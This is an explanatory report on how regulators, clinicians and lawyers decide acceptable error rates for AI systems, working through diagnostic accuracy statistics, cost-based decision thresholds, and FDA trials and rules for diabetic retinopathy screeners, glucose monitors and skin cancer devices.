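# How clinical and legal institutions decide acceptable AI error rates before deployment

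## Kinds of error and the cost of trading them

An acceptable error rate is a limit on how often a system may be wrong and still be used. Institutions that seldom had to put a number on this limit now face the question because of artificial intelligence (AI). Hospitals run software that reads scans and warns of patients about to deteriorate. Lawyers use AI to search documents and draft court filings, and public agencies buy it to sort cases or match faces. All of these systems make mistakes, so somebody has to decide how many to accept, either before deployment or after the mistakes have done damage. Companies and governments face a similar decision when they set safety limits for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, but they have much less experience with it. Medicine has dealt with the problem for much longer, and most of the vocabulary comes from diagnostic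 tests that didn't involve AI.

### Counting errors

A system that answers yes or no can make two kinds of error. A false negative is a real case that it misses, and a false positive is a non-case that it flags. Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the system catches, and specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged. Evaluators measure both against a reference standard, the best available source of correct answers, such as a biopsy or the joint grading of several experts.

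The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices. Its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) gives an example in which 220 people take both a new test and the reference standard. The test finds 44 of the 51 people with the condition and misses 7, a sensitivity of 86.3%. It clears 168 of the 169 people without the condition, a specificity of 99.4%.

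A different group of 51 sick patients would have given a somewhat different sensitivity figure. A study can only estimate a test's true sensitivity, according to the reporting advice in the EQUATOR Network's *24. Estimates of accuracy*. FDA therefore recommends a 95% confidence interval around each figure, and in the example the interval for sensitivity runs from 74.3% to 93.2%. The lower bound matters to anyone setting a minimum because it is the lowest true sensitivity compatible with the results at that level of confidence. A buyer who wanted at least 80% might accept the test based on the 86.3% estimate, although it could quite possibly miss one case in four. Testing more patients narrows the interval, so with 510 sick patients and the same proportion caught, the lower bound would be about 83%.

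Enrolling more patients does not reduce bias. FDA's example is a study that recruits very healthy and very sick people but skips the difficult cases in between, which makes any test look better than it will in a clinic. The reference standard can also be wrong. Under FDA's guidance, which method counts as the best available is a matter of "opinion and practice" among doctors, laboratories and regulators. Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues (2013) point out in *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research* that most conditions have no single error-free test, and researchers often fall back on a panel of experts. If the only comparator is another imperfect test, FDA asks for the term "positive percent agreement" instead of "sensitivity", because two tests can agree and both be wrong.

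### The same test in two places

Suppose a test has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and a clinic gives it to 1,000 people. How well the test serves them depends heavily on how many are sick.

| | 10 of 1,000 are sick | 200 of 1,000 are sick |
|---|---|---|
| Sick people caught | 9 | 180 |
| Sick people missed | 1 | 20 |
| False alarms | 99 | 80 |
| Alarms that are right | 9 of 108 (8%) | 180 of 260 (69%) |
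| Correct answers overall | 900 | 900 |

The positive predictive value is the share of alarms that are correct. In the first clinic it is 8%, so a doctor who operated on every alarm would operate on about eleven healthy people for each sick one. In the second clinic, more than two-thirds of alarms are correct. An alarm is therefore a useful reason to operate only in the second clinic, even though the test's accuracy, the share of all its answers that are right, is 90% in both. A machine that cleared every patient without examining them would be 99% accurate in the first clinic. FDA discourages describing a test by its overall agreement alone because that figure can be high even when the test performs very poorly on either people who have the condition or people who don't.

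Summary scores that mix the two errors have a similar defect. *Beyond accuracy* compares two tests with the same Youden index (sensitivity plus specificity, minus one) of 0.75. One produces mostly false alarms. The other produces about as many false alarms as missed cases at a prevalence of 20%, and more missed cases at 30%. *How to Ease the Pain of Taking a Diagnostic Point of Care Test to the Market* warns against comparing products by predictive value unless both were tested in populations with the same prevalence. A seller can raise a test's positive predictive value by testing where the disease is common.

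The table holds sensitivity and specificity fixed while prevalence changes, but in practice they can change with it. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* cites a review of 23 meta-analyses in which about one in three showed a significant link between prevalence and sensitivity or specificity. Specificity fell by 0.1 to 0.5 points for each point of added prevalence. If that slope held between the two clinics, the second would see between 95 and 156 false alarms, not 80. The test would still be useful there, but meeting a limit in one population is weak evidence that a product will meet it in another.

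### Moving the cut-off

Most AI systems do not produce a yes or a no. They produce a score, often a probability, and somebody picks the cut-off above which the score becomes an alarm. Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019), in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, show what follows from that choice with ADNEX, a statistical model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant from ultrasound features, a blood marker and the patient's age. In their data 41% of the tumours were malignant. Their sensitivities and specificities at four cut-offs give these counts per 1,000 women:

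| Cut-off | Sensitivity | Specificity | Cancers missed | False alarms | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 98% | 61% | 8 | 230 | 238 |
| 20% | 93% | 80% | 29 | 118 | 147 |
| 31% | 88% | 85% | 49 | 89 | 138 |
| 50% | 76% | 90% | 98 | 59 | 157 |

The model is the same in every row. Lowering the cut-off catches more cancers but also flags more women who don't have cancer, and raising it does the reverse. A better model would reduce this trade-off, but only a perfect one would eliminate it. A model that gives scores therefore has no single sensitivity, and a vendor who quotes one without the cut-off has given incomplete information.

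The 31% cut-off produces the fewest errors, but choosing it for that reason assumes that the two kinds of error are equally bad, which few people believe about cancer.

### The cost rule

Let p be the probability that a case is real. Let C_FP be the cost of a false positive and C_FN the cost of a false negative, and suppose for now that right decisions cost nothing. Acting goes wrong only if the case is not real, so the expected cost of acting is (1 − p) × C_FP. Holding back goes wrong only if it is real, so the expected cost of holding back is p × C_FN. Acting is the cheaper course when

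(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN

Adding p × C_FP to both sides gives C_FP < p × (C_FP + C_FN), and dividing gives the rule:

**act when p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)**

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the cut-off is 50%. If a miss is nine times as bad, the cut-off is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%.

Medicine and computer science both developed ways to set decision thresholds according to how bad each kind of error is. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer derived two cut-offs for the probability of disease, one above which a test is worth its risks and a higher one above which a doctor should treat without testing. Elkan (2001) gave the machine learning version in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*. He stressed that, counterintuitively, it can be right to act on the less likely possibility. For example, a bank may sensibly refuse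 a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

Even correct decisions usually carry some risk of harm, so the rule needs a small adjustment. Wynants and colleagues put the chance of death or severe illness at 95% for a woman whose cancer the model misses and at 15% for one whose cancer it catches. A miss therefore adds 80 percentage points of risk. A woman with a benign tumour who has unnecessary surgery runs a 5% risk of serious complications. This gives a cut-off of 5/(5 + 80), or about 6%. Applied to the table above, these estimates imply that errors at the 6% cut-off lead to about 18 additional cases of death or severe harm per 1,000 women, compared with about 44 at the 31% cut-off, which produces a hundred fewer errors.

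The rule also shows that the test in the first clinic, described earlier as "useless", can be useful, depending on how someone weighs a miss against a false alarm. An alarm there meant an 8% chance of disease. That is high enough to act on for someone who uses the ovarian cancer ratio of sixteen to one, but not for someone who thinks a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm.

This works only if ten in a hundred patients with a score of 10% have the disease, a property statisticians call calibration. Developers often train models on equal numbers of sick and healthy cases, and such a model will overstate the risk where disease is rare unless someone corrects it for the real prevalence. *Practical Statistical Considerations for the Clinical Validation of AI/ML-enabled Medical Diagnostic Devices*, by three FDA statisticians (Chen, Lu and Simonetti, 2023), lists this among the routine problems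 of validating risk scores.

### Whose costs

Data can show how often unnecessary surgery causes a blood clot, but deciding how many unnecessary operations to accept for each cancer detected is a value judgement. Wynants and colleagues accept 16 in their example and add that a more risk-averse person might justify a cut-off of 1%, which means accepting 99. The rule can also be applied in reverse to find the weighting implied by any cut-off already in use. In *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education*, a cut-off of 5% for sending a sample on to an expert implies that a missed cancer is about 19 times as bad as an unnecessary referral. A cut-off of 30% implies that it is only about 2.3 times as bad.

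The assumed ratio between the harm of a miss and the harm of a false alarm can greatly change a system's error rates, even when the model stays the same. *Label leakage unmasked*, an audit of autism screening models, varied this ratio for one model. When a miss counted the same as a false alarm, the cut-off that minimized the weighted errors was 0.48, and the model caught half of the positive cases. When a miss counted five times as much, that cut-off fell to 0.14 and the model caught 99.8% of positive cases, but the share of alarms that were correct dropped from 61% to 41%.

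Reasonable people pick different ratios. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) builds the patient's preferences into the formula, so a patient who minds the harms of treatment twice as much as the harms of the disease gets a cut-off twice as high. Expert bodies also differ. In 2013 the two main American heart associations lowered the risk at which they recommended preventive treatment for cardiovascular disease, and the US Preventive Services Task Force later raised it.

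A small survey suggests that doctors already use unwritten cut-offs when deciding whether to treat. *How do physicians decide to treat* (Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues, 2014) asked 41 participants, nearly all practising physicians, about hypothetical patients and varied the ratio of benefit to harm. Fewer chose to treat as the ratio fell, as the rule predicts, but a model that added intuition and anticipated regret fitted their answers better than the rule alone.

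Setting a limit on errors requires the same judgement as choosing a cut-off. A regulator who demands 98% sensitivity from the ovarian model instead of 88% has decided that catching 41 more cancers justifies about 140 more false alarms. One who demands high specificity has decided that it does not. Relying on the software's default settings still involves a judgement, because many standard methods treat both kinds of error as equally serious.

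### From items to documents

A limit on errors also needs a unit, such as the citation or the whole brief. Lawyers have learned this from fabricated citations, which are references in court filings to cases or quotations that do not exist. If 1% of the citations an AI system produces are false, and the errors are independent, then about 26% of briefs with 30 citations will contain at least one false citation (1 − 0.99^30). In general, with an error rate e per item and n items per document, the share of documents with at least one error is 1 − (1 − e)^n. To get the share of faulty briefs down to 1%, the error rate per citation would have to be about one in 3,000.

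Independence is a strong assumption. Errors may well cluster, because a system that invents one case on an obscure point is likely to invent another. If they clustered completely, so that a brief's citations were either all false or all sound, only 1% of briefs would be affected. If no brief had more than one false citation, 30% would be affected. An error rate of 1% per citation is compatible with anything in that range, so the error rate for briefs has to be measured directly.

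### Three ways to settle it

Institutions have three ways to decide how much error is acceptable. One is for a regulator or buyer to set a minimum level of performance before testing begins. In the version that Chen and colleagues describe, the system passes if the lower confidence bound on its measured performance exceeds that minimum. The minimum reflects a judgement about how serious the errors are, and because it is written down, others can at least dispute it.

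Another approach is to test the system against clinicians on the same patients and require it to do as well, or not much worse. Nobody needs to name an acceptable error rate, but the standard then includes the clinicians' mistakes and whatever balance they happened to strike between misses and false alarms.

In the remaining approach, institutions set no error rate. They require a person, such as the lawyer who signs a brief, to check the system's output, and they punish that person when an error gets through. How much checking is enough then depends on how much effort it takes and how much the person fears the penalty.

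## How a device trial tests AI against a fixed minimum

In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first AI system in any field of medicine allowed to give a diagnosis without a clinician checking it. The system looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that is a leading cause of blindness in working-age adults. Specialists can treat the disease if they find it early, but fewer than half of Americans with diabetes get the recommended eye examinations. The company, IDx, wanted primary care clinics to do the screening. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes the trial behind the authorisation in enough detail to show what passing a preset minimum proves.

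### Setting up the trial

Between January and July 2017, ten primary care practices enrolled 900 adults with diabetes and no known retinopathy. Staff who had never photographed an eye took a four-hour course, then photographed each patient's eyes, taking two pictures per eye. The AI system, IDx-DR, returned one of three outputs: more than mild retinopathy detected, not detected, or image quality insufficient. After three failed attempts, staff widened the patient's pupils with drops and tried again.

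Certified photographers then examined the same patients with better equipment. They took stereo photographs that covered more than twice as much of the retina, along with a scan that measures its thickness. Three experienced readers at a specialist centre in Wisconsin graded the photographs by majority vote, without seeing the AI's results. Their grading was the reference standard. A patient counted as having the disease if either eye had more than mild retinopathy or swelling at the centre of the retina.

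IDx paid for the trial and stood to profit from a good result, so the design kept the company away from its own product. An outside firm locked the software, including its cut-off, before the first patient arrived, so nobody could adjust the cut-off after seeing which patients the system had missed. The firm also held the images and results in escrow and did all the maintenance until the data were final. The protocol allowed no interim analysis, which prevented anyone from stopping the trial early because the results happened to look good. Chen and colleagues list locking the algorithm and hiding the test data from its developers among the good practices for any such study. Outside custody goes further because it doesn't depend on the developer's word.

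### What counted as a pass

The system would pass only if the trial data disproved two claims, called null hypotheses: that its true sensitivity was below 75% and that its true specificity was below 77.5%. Rejecting the first required a result that a system with a true sensitivity of 75% would match less than 2.5% of the time. In practice, this means the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity had to be above 75%.

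Abràmoff and colleagues give a second, higher pair of figures, 85% and 82.5%, and call them "superiority endpoints". The FDA's decision summary, available on Innolitics' *IDx-DR* page, calls them "performance thresholds".

| | Null hypothesis | Stated goal | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | below 75% | 85% | 87.2% | 81.8% to 91.2% |
| Specificity | below 77.5% | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3% to 92.7% |

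For specificity, the whole interval lies above both figures. For sensitivity, the lower bound is 81.8%, so the trial ruled out a sensitivity under 75% but did not establish one above 85%. Abràmoff and colleagues' statement that the system exceeded its 85% endpoint is true of the point estimate, the single best guess from the data.

IDx-DR caught 173 of the 198 people with the disease whose results could count. By an ordinary binomial calculation, catching about 161 would have been enough to reject the hypothesis of 75% sensitivity, while showing a sensitivity above 85% would have taken about 179. A system with a true sensitivity of 80% would have had roughly a one-in-three chance of passing.

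The statisticians used the 85% figure to work out how many patients the trial needed for a good system to be likely to pass. They assumed that a good system would have a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 82.5%. To have at least an 85% chance of rejecting each null hypothesis if those assumptions were right, they needed 149 people with the disease and 682 without it.

Abràmoff and colleagues say only that the goals reflected "anticipated enrollment numbers" and regulatory requirements. So the goals depended partly on how many patients the company expected to recruit, not only on how many missed cases anyone thought tolerable. The 75% minimum was above the 33% to 73% sensitivity that earlier studies had found for ophthalmologists, though it may look low for a system that works unsupervised.

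### Finding enough sick patients

The trial needed 149 people with the disease, but most people who come for screening don't have it. Partway through, researchers began to seek out patients with poorly controlled blood sugar, who are more likely to have retinopathy. Statisticians call this enrichment. Of the 319 analysed participants recruited this way, 101 (32%) had the disease, compared with 97 of the other 500 (19%). The statistician who triggered the change could not see the AI's outputs or the disease grades.

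Enrichment can make a test look more accurate if the extra patients have more advanced disease, which is easier to detect. The analysis plan corrected specificity for the change in recruitment, raising it from 89.5% to 90.7%, but did not correct sensitivity. The sensitivity of 87.2% therefore comes from a group with more high-risk patients than a typical clinic would see. Abràmoff and colleagues found no significant link between blood sugar and sensitivity, which is somewhat reassuring, but 198 cases are too few to rule out a modest link.

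Enrichment also raised the trial's positive predictive value to 73%. The same sensitivity and specificity would give about 69% at the 19% prevalence among normally recruited patients.

### Patients without a result

The main result excludes 73 of the 892 people who completed the procedures. The reading centre had not completed a grading for 40 of them, and IDx-DR rejected the images of the other 33. FDA's summary gives these counts as 35 and 38. Nearly half of the excluded patients had a clouded lens or one that the graders could not assess, compared with a tenth of the patients in the analysis.

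Abràmoff and colleagues calculated a worst case by assuming that the AI had been wrong about all 40 without a grading. Sensitivity dropped to 80.7% (interval 76.7% to 84.2%). The lower bound stayed above 75%, so the system would still have passed, but the whole interval was now below 85%.

This worst case leaves out the 33 people whose images the system rejected, 10 of whom had the disease. Chen and colleagues explain that if two products use the same diagnostic algorithm, the one that rejects images more readily will probably look more accurate, because some of the images it rejects as poor are actually just difficult. They recommend a worst-case calculation that counts every rejected image as an error. Adding the 10 patients with the disease whose images were rejected to the worst case for the missing gradings would lower IDx-DR's sensitivity to about 77%, and the lower bound would fall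 below 75%.

That count is harsh because those 10 people got no result from IDx-DR, rather than a result saying their eyes were healthy. Under the device's label, clinics should retest or refer anyone who gets no result. Whether a rejected image is an error depends on whether the clinic does this, which an accuracy trial doesn't measure.

### Which cases the system missed

IDx-DR missed 25 of the 198 people with the disease, but few of the people it missed were in immediate danger. The photographs showed sight-threatening retinopathy in 38 patients, and the system caught 37 of them, a sensitivity of 97.4% (interval 86.2% to 99.9%). The thickness scans revealed swelling that the photographs had not shown. When the graders used both, they counted 51 patients with sight-threatening disease, of whom the system caught 47, or 92.2%.

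FDA reasoned that retinopathy progresses slowly, so a later screening can catch a patient whom the system misses this year. It considered false alarms a small risk because they lead to an eye examination that people with diabetes should have every year anyway. In the summary, FDA does not express the two harms as a ratio or derive the 75% or the 85% from this reasoning.

Repeat screening is a limited safeguard because the system will probably repeat its mistake on an unchanged eye. In a separate study of consistency, staff put 24 people through the whole procedure ten times each, and 23 of them got the same answer every time. If misses were independent, a system that misses 13% of cases would miss the same patient twice in a row less than 2% of the time, but this consistency suggests they are not. A second screening helps mainly because the disease may have become more visible by then, and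 only if the patient comes back.

### From the laboratory to the clinic

An almost identical version of IDx-DR had achieved a sensitivity of 97% on a laboratory collection of images. In the clinics, sensitivity was 87%, so the share of missed cases rose from 3% to 13%.

Abràmoff and colleagues had expected a drop and offer several reasons for it. Beginners took the pictures, and the patients were people who came to a clinic, not cases from an existing collection. The reference standard was also stricter. In the laboratory, the experts graded the same flat images that the software received, so they could not count disease that was not visible in them. In the trial, the experts had wider stereo photographs. Part of the drop therefore comes from counting misses that the laboratory test could not detect.

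The choice of grading scale alone can change the result by more than that. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* describes a Dutch study of IDx-DR in which specialists graded patients' images under two recognised sets of criteria. Sensitivity was 91% under one and 68% under the other, so a minimum of 75% means little unless the criteria for a case are also fixed.

### A later trial with a stricter test

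AEYE-DS, a competing system from AEYE Health, needs only one picture of each eye. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, August 2026) reports results from the three studies behind the system's two FDA clearances. The paper gives the total as more than 1,200 patients, but one study re-examined 317 people from another, so the number of different people is nearer 900.

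The goals were 82% for sensitivity and 87% for specificity. They nearly match the lower bounds in FDA's summary of the IDx-DR trial, 81.9% and 86.9%, which suggests that AEYE based its minimum on the older product's performance. AEYE's sensitivity goal was lower than IDx-DR's 85%, but the lower confidence bound in AEYE's main study had to exceed it, a test that IDx-DR's own result would have narrowly failed.

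| Study | Sensitivity | Lower bound (goal 82%) | Specificity | Lower bound (goal 87%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop camera, one image per eye | 93.0% | 83.3% | 91.4% | 88.2% |
| Desktop camera, two images per eye | 94.7% | 85.6% | 88.6% | 85.2% |
| Handheld camera, first study | 92% | 79% | 94% | 90% |
| Handheld camera, second study | 93% | 80% | 89% | 85% |

The main study, in the first row, passed by a single patient. It used no enrichment, so only 57 of the people analysed had the disease, and AEYE-DS detected 53 of them. With 52, the lower bound would have been about 81% and the study would have failed. The analysis covered 462 of the 531 people enrolled, and one more missed case among the 69 left out would also have made the study fail.

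With two images per eye, the system missed its specificity goal. According to the summary on Innolitics' *AEYE-DS* page, the company argued that the better sensitivity justified some unnecessary referrals. FDA cleared the product with instructions that allow either mode. The two-image mode was a secondary test, but its clearance shows that regulators do not always enforce a written minimum.

Dvey-Aharon and colleagues write that the results exceeded the goals across all three studies. For the handheld camera, all the point estimates exceeded the goals, but only one of the four lower bounds did, the one for specificity in the first study. Each handheld study had only about 40 people with the disease, so even with a measured sensitivity of 92% or 93%, the true value could be below 82%. FDA nevertheless cleared the handheld version. Its summary (FDA, 2024) adds that when the graders also used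 thickness scans, sensitivity in the second study was 90%, with a lower bound of 77%.

The paper also presents 93% as an improvement on IDx-DR's 87%. It may be an improvement, but the two confidence intervals mostly overlap, and the trials recruited different mixes of patients.

### Routine use

The biggest problem in practice has been getting usable pictures. Poschkamp, Kantz and colleagues (2025), in *Customizing AI-based screening with real-world data*, followed 1,716 patients at a German diabetes centre that photographed eyes without widening the pupils. IDx-DR rejected the images of 25.5% of them, and another 7.8% had no complete set of pictures. In the trial, 23.6% of participants needed drops to widen their pupils before the system could produce a result, so a clinic that leaves out the drops is not using the procedure that passed. Other centres have had the same problem. Hanhart,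 Celi and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, put the share of unusable images at 12% to 43% without drops and 3.4% with them.

Sensitivity was 90.2% among the German patients who got a result, slightly better than in the trial, but 52.7% among all patients. Of the 313 people with more than mild disease, the system flagged 165, cleared 18 and gave no result for 130. If the clinic also sends everyone without a result to a specialist, 94% of the 313 get there. However, 900 of all 1,716 patients then need a specialist's examination, so the system avoids a little under half of these examinations. The results are only roughly comparable with the trial's, because the centre also treated children and many people with long-standing diabetes, and its reference standard was one ophthalmologist's examination.

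Products of the same type also differ widely. In *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy* (2025), Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues ran eight commercial systems on images from 202,886 visits to a London screening programme. They invited IDx's successor company, but it did not take part. Sensitivity for disease that needs referral ranged from 83.7% to 98.7%, and the share of healthy patients flagged ranged from 4.3% to 61.4%. England expects its human graders to exceed 85% sensitivity and 80% specificity. On the overall figures, only one of the eight systems met both requirements, and only when ungradable cases were left out. The specificity requirement may be too strict for software that decides which images a person should look at, because a false alarm takes a few minutes of a grader's time.

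In smaller studies, whether the AI passed again depended on the minimum chosen and the condition tested. An Oslo pilot, *Comparison of Validity and Reliability of Manual Consensus Grading vs. Automated AI*, found 89.7% sensitivity and 83.0% specificity for referable disease. That specificity would meet the English standard but not the 95% the British Diabetic Association asks for. At a public clinic in India, *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* recorded a sensitivity of 78.9% for referable disease but only 26.5% for swelling at the centre of the retina, a gap that a single minimum for "retinopathy" could hide.

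Software also changes after its trial. According to Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3* page, IDx tested an updated version of its product on stored data from the original trial's participants and obtained a sensitivity of 87.7%. Reusing the data is cheap and allows a direct comparison with the old version. But it cannot reveal problems that arise only in other patients, and it departs from the advice of Chen and colleagues that test subjects should not have taken part in any earlier investigation of the product.

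Much less is known about whether these systems save people's sight. Hanhart and colleagues note that studies mainly measure accuracy and screening efficiency. Getting at-risk patients to a specialist is a step toward saving their sight. In *Autonomous AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening at primary care*, Leong, Wolf and colleagues (2026) studied 3,745 adults with diabetes at Johns Hopkins clinics and found that AI screening was associated with more at-risk patients turning up for eye care. Other differences between the patients may explain some of this association.

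## Who sets the limits for medical devices

IDx-DR was the first product of its kind, so IDx had no competitor's limits to copy. Later manufacturers usually have more guidance. A limit can come from a regulation, expert advisers or a product already on sale. If none of these provides a number, the manufacturer has to choose one and defend it.

In the United States, who sets the limits depends on how a device reaches the market. According to FDA's *Classification of the Integrated Continuous Glucose Monitoring System* (2022), a new type of device starts in class III, which has the strictest controls, until FDA decides otherwise. Class III devices need premarket approval, which requires the manufacturer to submit its own evidence of safety and effectiveness and details of how and where it makes the product.

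The 510(k) route is less demanding. The manufacturer shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a similar device already legally on sale. The two must have the same intended use. If their technology differs, the new device must be as safe and effective as the predicate and raise no different questions about safety.

The De Novo route is for new types of device that have no predicate but do not need the strictest controls. FDA usually puts such a device in class II and writes special controls, requirements that every later device of the same type must also meet. The first device then becomes a predicate for later devices.

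### A regulation with numbers

Special controls can include exact and detailed error limits, as the rule for continuous glucose monitors does. The rule covers sensors, not AI, but the readings can go straight to software that doses insulin, so a wrong reading can cause a wrong dose without anyone checking it.

FDA wrote the rule when it authorised the Dexcom G6 monitor in March 2018. The manufacturer has to compare the monitor's readings with laboratory measurements of blood taken at the same time. The limits depend on the monitor's reading, in milligrams of glucose per decilitre (mg/dL):

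| Monitor's reading | Close to the laboratory value | Required share | Not far from it | Required share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 70 | within 15 mg/dL | over 85% | within 40 mg/dL | over 98% |
| 70 to 180 | within 15% | over 70% | within 40% | over 99% |
| Above 180 | within 15% | over 80% | within 40% | over 99% |

In each case, the lower 95% confidence bound must exceed the required share. Across the whole range, the lower bound on the share of readings within 20% of the laboratory value must exceed 87%.

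The rule allows fewer large errors than small ones. A monitor can pass with nearly 30% of its mid-range readings off by more than 15%, but fewer than 1% can be off by more than 40%. In the study, the monitor must never read below 70 when the true value is above 180, or above 180 when the true value is below 70. Someone whose glucose is 60 but whose monitor shows 190 might take insulin, which would push a dangerously low level lower.

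FDA also limits errors in the direction of change. At most 1% of readings may show glucose rising by more than 1 mg/dL per minute when it is really falling by more than 2, and the same limit applies in reverse. FDA says all these limits address the harm of treatment based on a false reading, but it does not explain how it chose the percentages.

A larger study makes a good monitor more likely to violate the ban on mixing up high and low, but also more likely to pass the limits in the table. Suppose each reading has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of this mistake. The monitor has a 90% chance of avoiding it in a study with 1,000 readings in the relevant ranges, but only a 37% chance with 10,000. No study can prove that a monitor will never make the mistake, since one that takes a reading every five minutes produces about 105,000 a year.

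Even this rule leaves some things to judgement. It has no separate figures for children. The manufacturer has to show that accuracy is similar in children and adults, or explain why it doesn't need the data. Gaps in the readings must not be "clinically significant", but FDA does not say how long a gap has to be to count as significant.

### What the skin cancer panel wanted

In July 2022, the FDA asked a panel of outside experts, most of them doctors, how accurate AI for skin lesions should be. Some of these products help a dermatologist decide whether to take a biopsy. Others might one day be phone apps that tell people at home whether to see a doctor. In Chen's *Introduction and Panel Overview* (2022), a set of slides for the meeting, FDA staff proposed the same minimums for all of them: 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity for melanoma, and 80% on both measures for the two more common skin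 cancers, basal cell and squamous cell carcinoma.

The proposed sensitivity is higher for melanoma because missing it is worse. Five-year survival is 99% if doctors find melanoma before it spreads and 32% once it has reached distant parts of the body, whereas basal cell carcinoma almost never spreads. Staff told the panel that the numbers came from dermatologists' performance. That performance depends on how dermatologists examine the skin. In a review cited in the slides, examination by eye had 76% sensitivity and 75% specificity for melanoma, while examination with a dermatoscope, a lighted magnifier, had 92% and 95%. The proposed 70% specificity is lower than the specificity of either method.

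The panel did not like the table. Dermatologist Veronica Rotemberg said that absolute figures would not be enough and asked for trials in the setting where people would use the device (FDA, *General and Plastic Surgery Devices Panel* transcript, 2022). Biostatistician Steven Skates pointed out that even dermatologists' sensitivity varies between groups of patients. He wanted manufacturers to show that a doctor catches more cancers with the device than without it.

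Skates would accept some loss of specificity. He suggested setting the limit by the balance between misses and false alarms that dermatologists had achieved in the trials of two approved devices, and holding every later device to that balance. This reverses the cost rule by taking the ratio from what specialists already do.

The chair, Hobart Harris, asked whether the panel would want FDA to approve a device that caught 60% or 65% of cancers in a trial where doctors caught 50%. Skates replied that this would show effectiveness but that safety needed a separate judgement. Murad Alam, another dermatologist, worried about trials with unusually poor doctors, in which the computer was "a little better than the blindfolded".

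Rotemberg suggested a minimum improvement of 10%, but did not say whether she meant a relative improvement or percentage points. In Harris's example, the target would be 55% if she meant a relative improvement and 60% if she meant percentage points.

Alam wanted fixed numbers for one group of products, those that laypeople use alone. He proposed at least 95% sensitivity and 80% to 90% specificity. Nobody knows how well laypeople spot melanoma, so there is no baseline to improve on. He admitted his figures were arbitrary. Paula Bourelly, a dermatologist in private practice, wanted such products to perform as well as a dermatologist because a user who gets a false negative may never see one.

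Rotemberg and Alam also argued that devices for laypeople need higher standards because so few of the moles they check will be melanoma. Alam took this as a reason for higher sensitivity, but specificity matters much more here. If one lesion in 1,000 is a melanoma, a device that just met FDA's proposed minimums would raise about 333 false alarms for each melanoma it caught. Raising its sensitivity to 95% would reduce that only to about 315, while raising its specificity to 90% would reduce it to 111. Bourelly made a better argument for high sensitivity.

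By the end of the meeting, Harris observed that nobody seemed comfortable with numbers that applied in every case. FDA's *24 Hour Summary General and Plastic Surgery Devices Advisory Committee Meeting* (2022) records that the panel favoured proof that a device improves its user's performance or benefits patients, along with some assurance of safety. The panel also wanted stricter limits for devices that work alone than for those that assist a doctor.

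### What skin devices then had to show

The first test of this advice was DermaSensor, a handheld device that shines light on a lesion and analyses the light that returns. In January 2024, FDA authorised it through the De Novo route to help doctors who are not dermatologists decide whether to refer a patient. FDA's summary, on Innolitics' *DEN230008* page, describes a main trial with 1,579 lesions and several studies in which doctors judged lesions with and without the device's result.

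The trial used a fixed minimum as well as a comparison. According to the manufacturer, DermaSensor, the goal was 90% sensitivity, a figure based on published studies of dermatologists. The device reached 95.5%, against 83.0% for the primary care doctors in the trial. In two other studies, doctors' sensitivity rose when they had the device's result, from 82.0% to 91.4% in one and from 80.5% to 86.3% in the other, which was on pigmented lesions.

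Its specificity was 20.7%, about 50 percentage points below what FDA staff had proposed for melanoma in 2022. The device cleared about 280 of the 1,355 harmless lesions and flagged the rest, so about five out of six alarms were false. In its summary, FDA defends a nearly identical figure from an earlier dataset by arguing that finding skin cancer matters more than avoiding excess referrals. The device would probably clear a much larger share of ordinary moles, because doctors had already found every lesion in the trial suspicious enough to biopsy.

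On its second day, the 2022 panel discussed MelaFind and Nevisense, two older devices that help dermatologists decide whether to biopsy a possible melanoma. FDA wanted to move them from class III to class II, which would let competitors use the 510(k) route. FDA's *24 Hour Summary* (2022) of that day notes that several members opposed the change. The chief executive of the company that makes Nevisense also opposed it. The company had already taken the device through premarket approval and stood to face more competition.

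FDA made the change anyway, nearly four years later. In FDA's *Reclassification of Optical Diagnostic Devices for Melanoma Detection and Electrical Impedance Spectrometers* (2026), the agency acknowledges that most panel members thought more information was necessary. It answers that it has enough evidence for devices that only assist a specialist. The new special controls require:

- at least 90% sensitivity for lesions that are likely to spread, or a clinical reason for accepting less
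- a clinical justification for whatever specificity the device achieves
- proof that doctors are more accurate with the device than without it
- results for different ages, skin types and parts of the body
- monitoring after the device goes on sale, unless FDA decides that the earlier data are sufficient.

The panel had asked for the requirement that doctors improve. It had resisted fixed numbers like the 90%, although FDA presents that figure as a response to the panel's concern about missed cancers.

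The 90% limit is looser than the limits for glucose monitors because the rule does not include a confidence bound. One commenter had asked FDA to require a lower confidence bound above 90%. In a trial with 100 melanomas, the device would then have to catch 96 instead of 90.

FDA set no minimum for specificity, and the history of MelaFind suggests that this could matter. FDA approved the device in 2011, but according to Dermatology Times' *AI Enabled Devices Equip PCPs to Provide Specialty Care*, it left the market because its specificity of about 10% led to unnecessary biopsies. Nevisense, with 96% sensitivity and 34% specificity, is still on sale.

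A device that flags everything has a sensitivity of 100%. The rule guards against such devices mainly by requiring doctors to be more accurate when using the device, but it does not specify how to measure accuracy. The protection would be weak if a manufacturer could meet this requirement by showing higher sensitivity alone.

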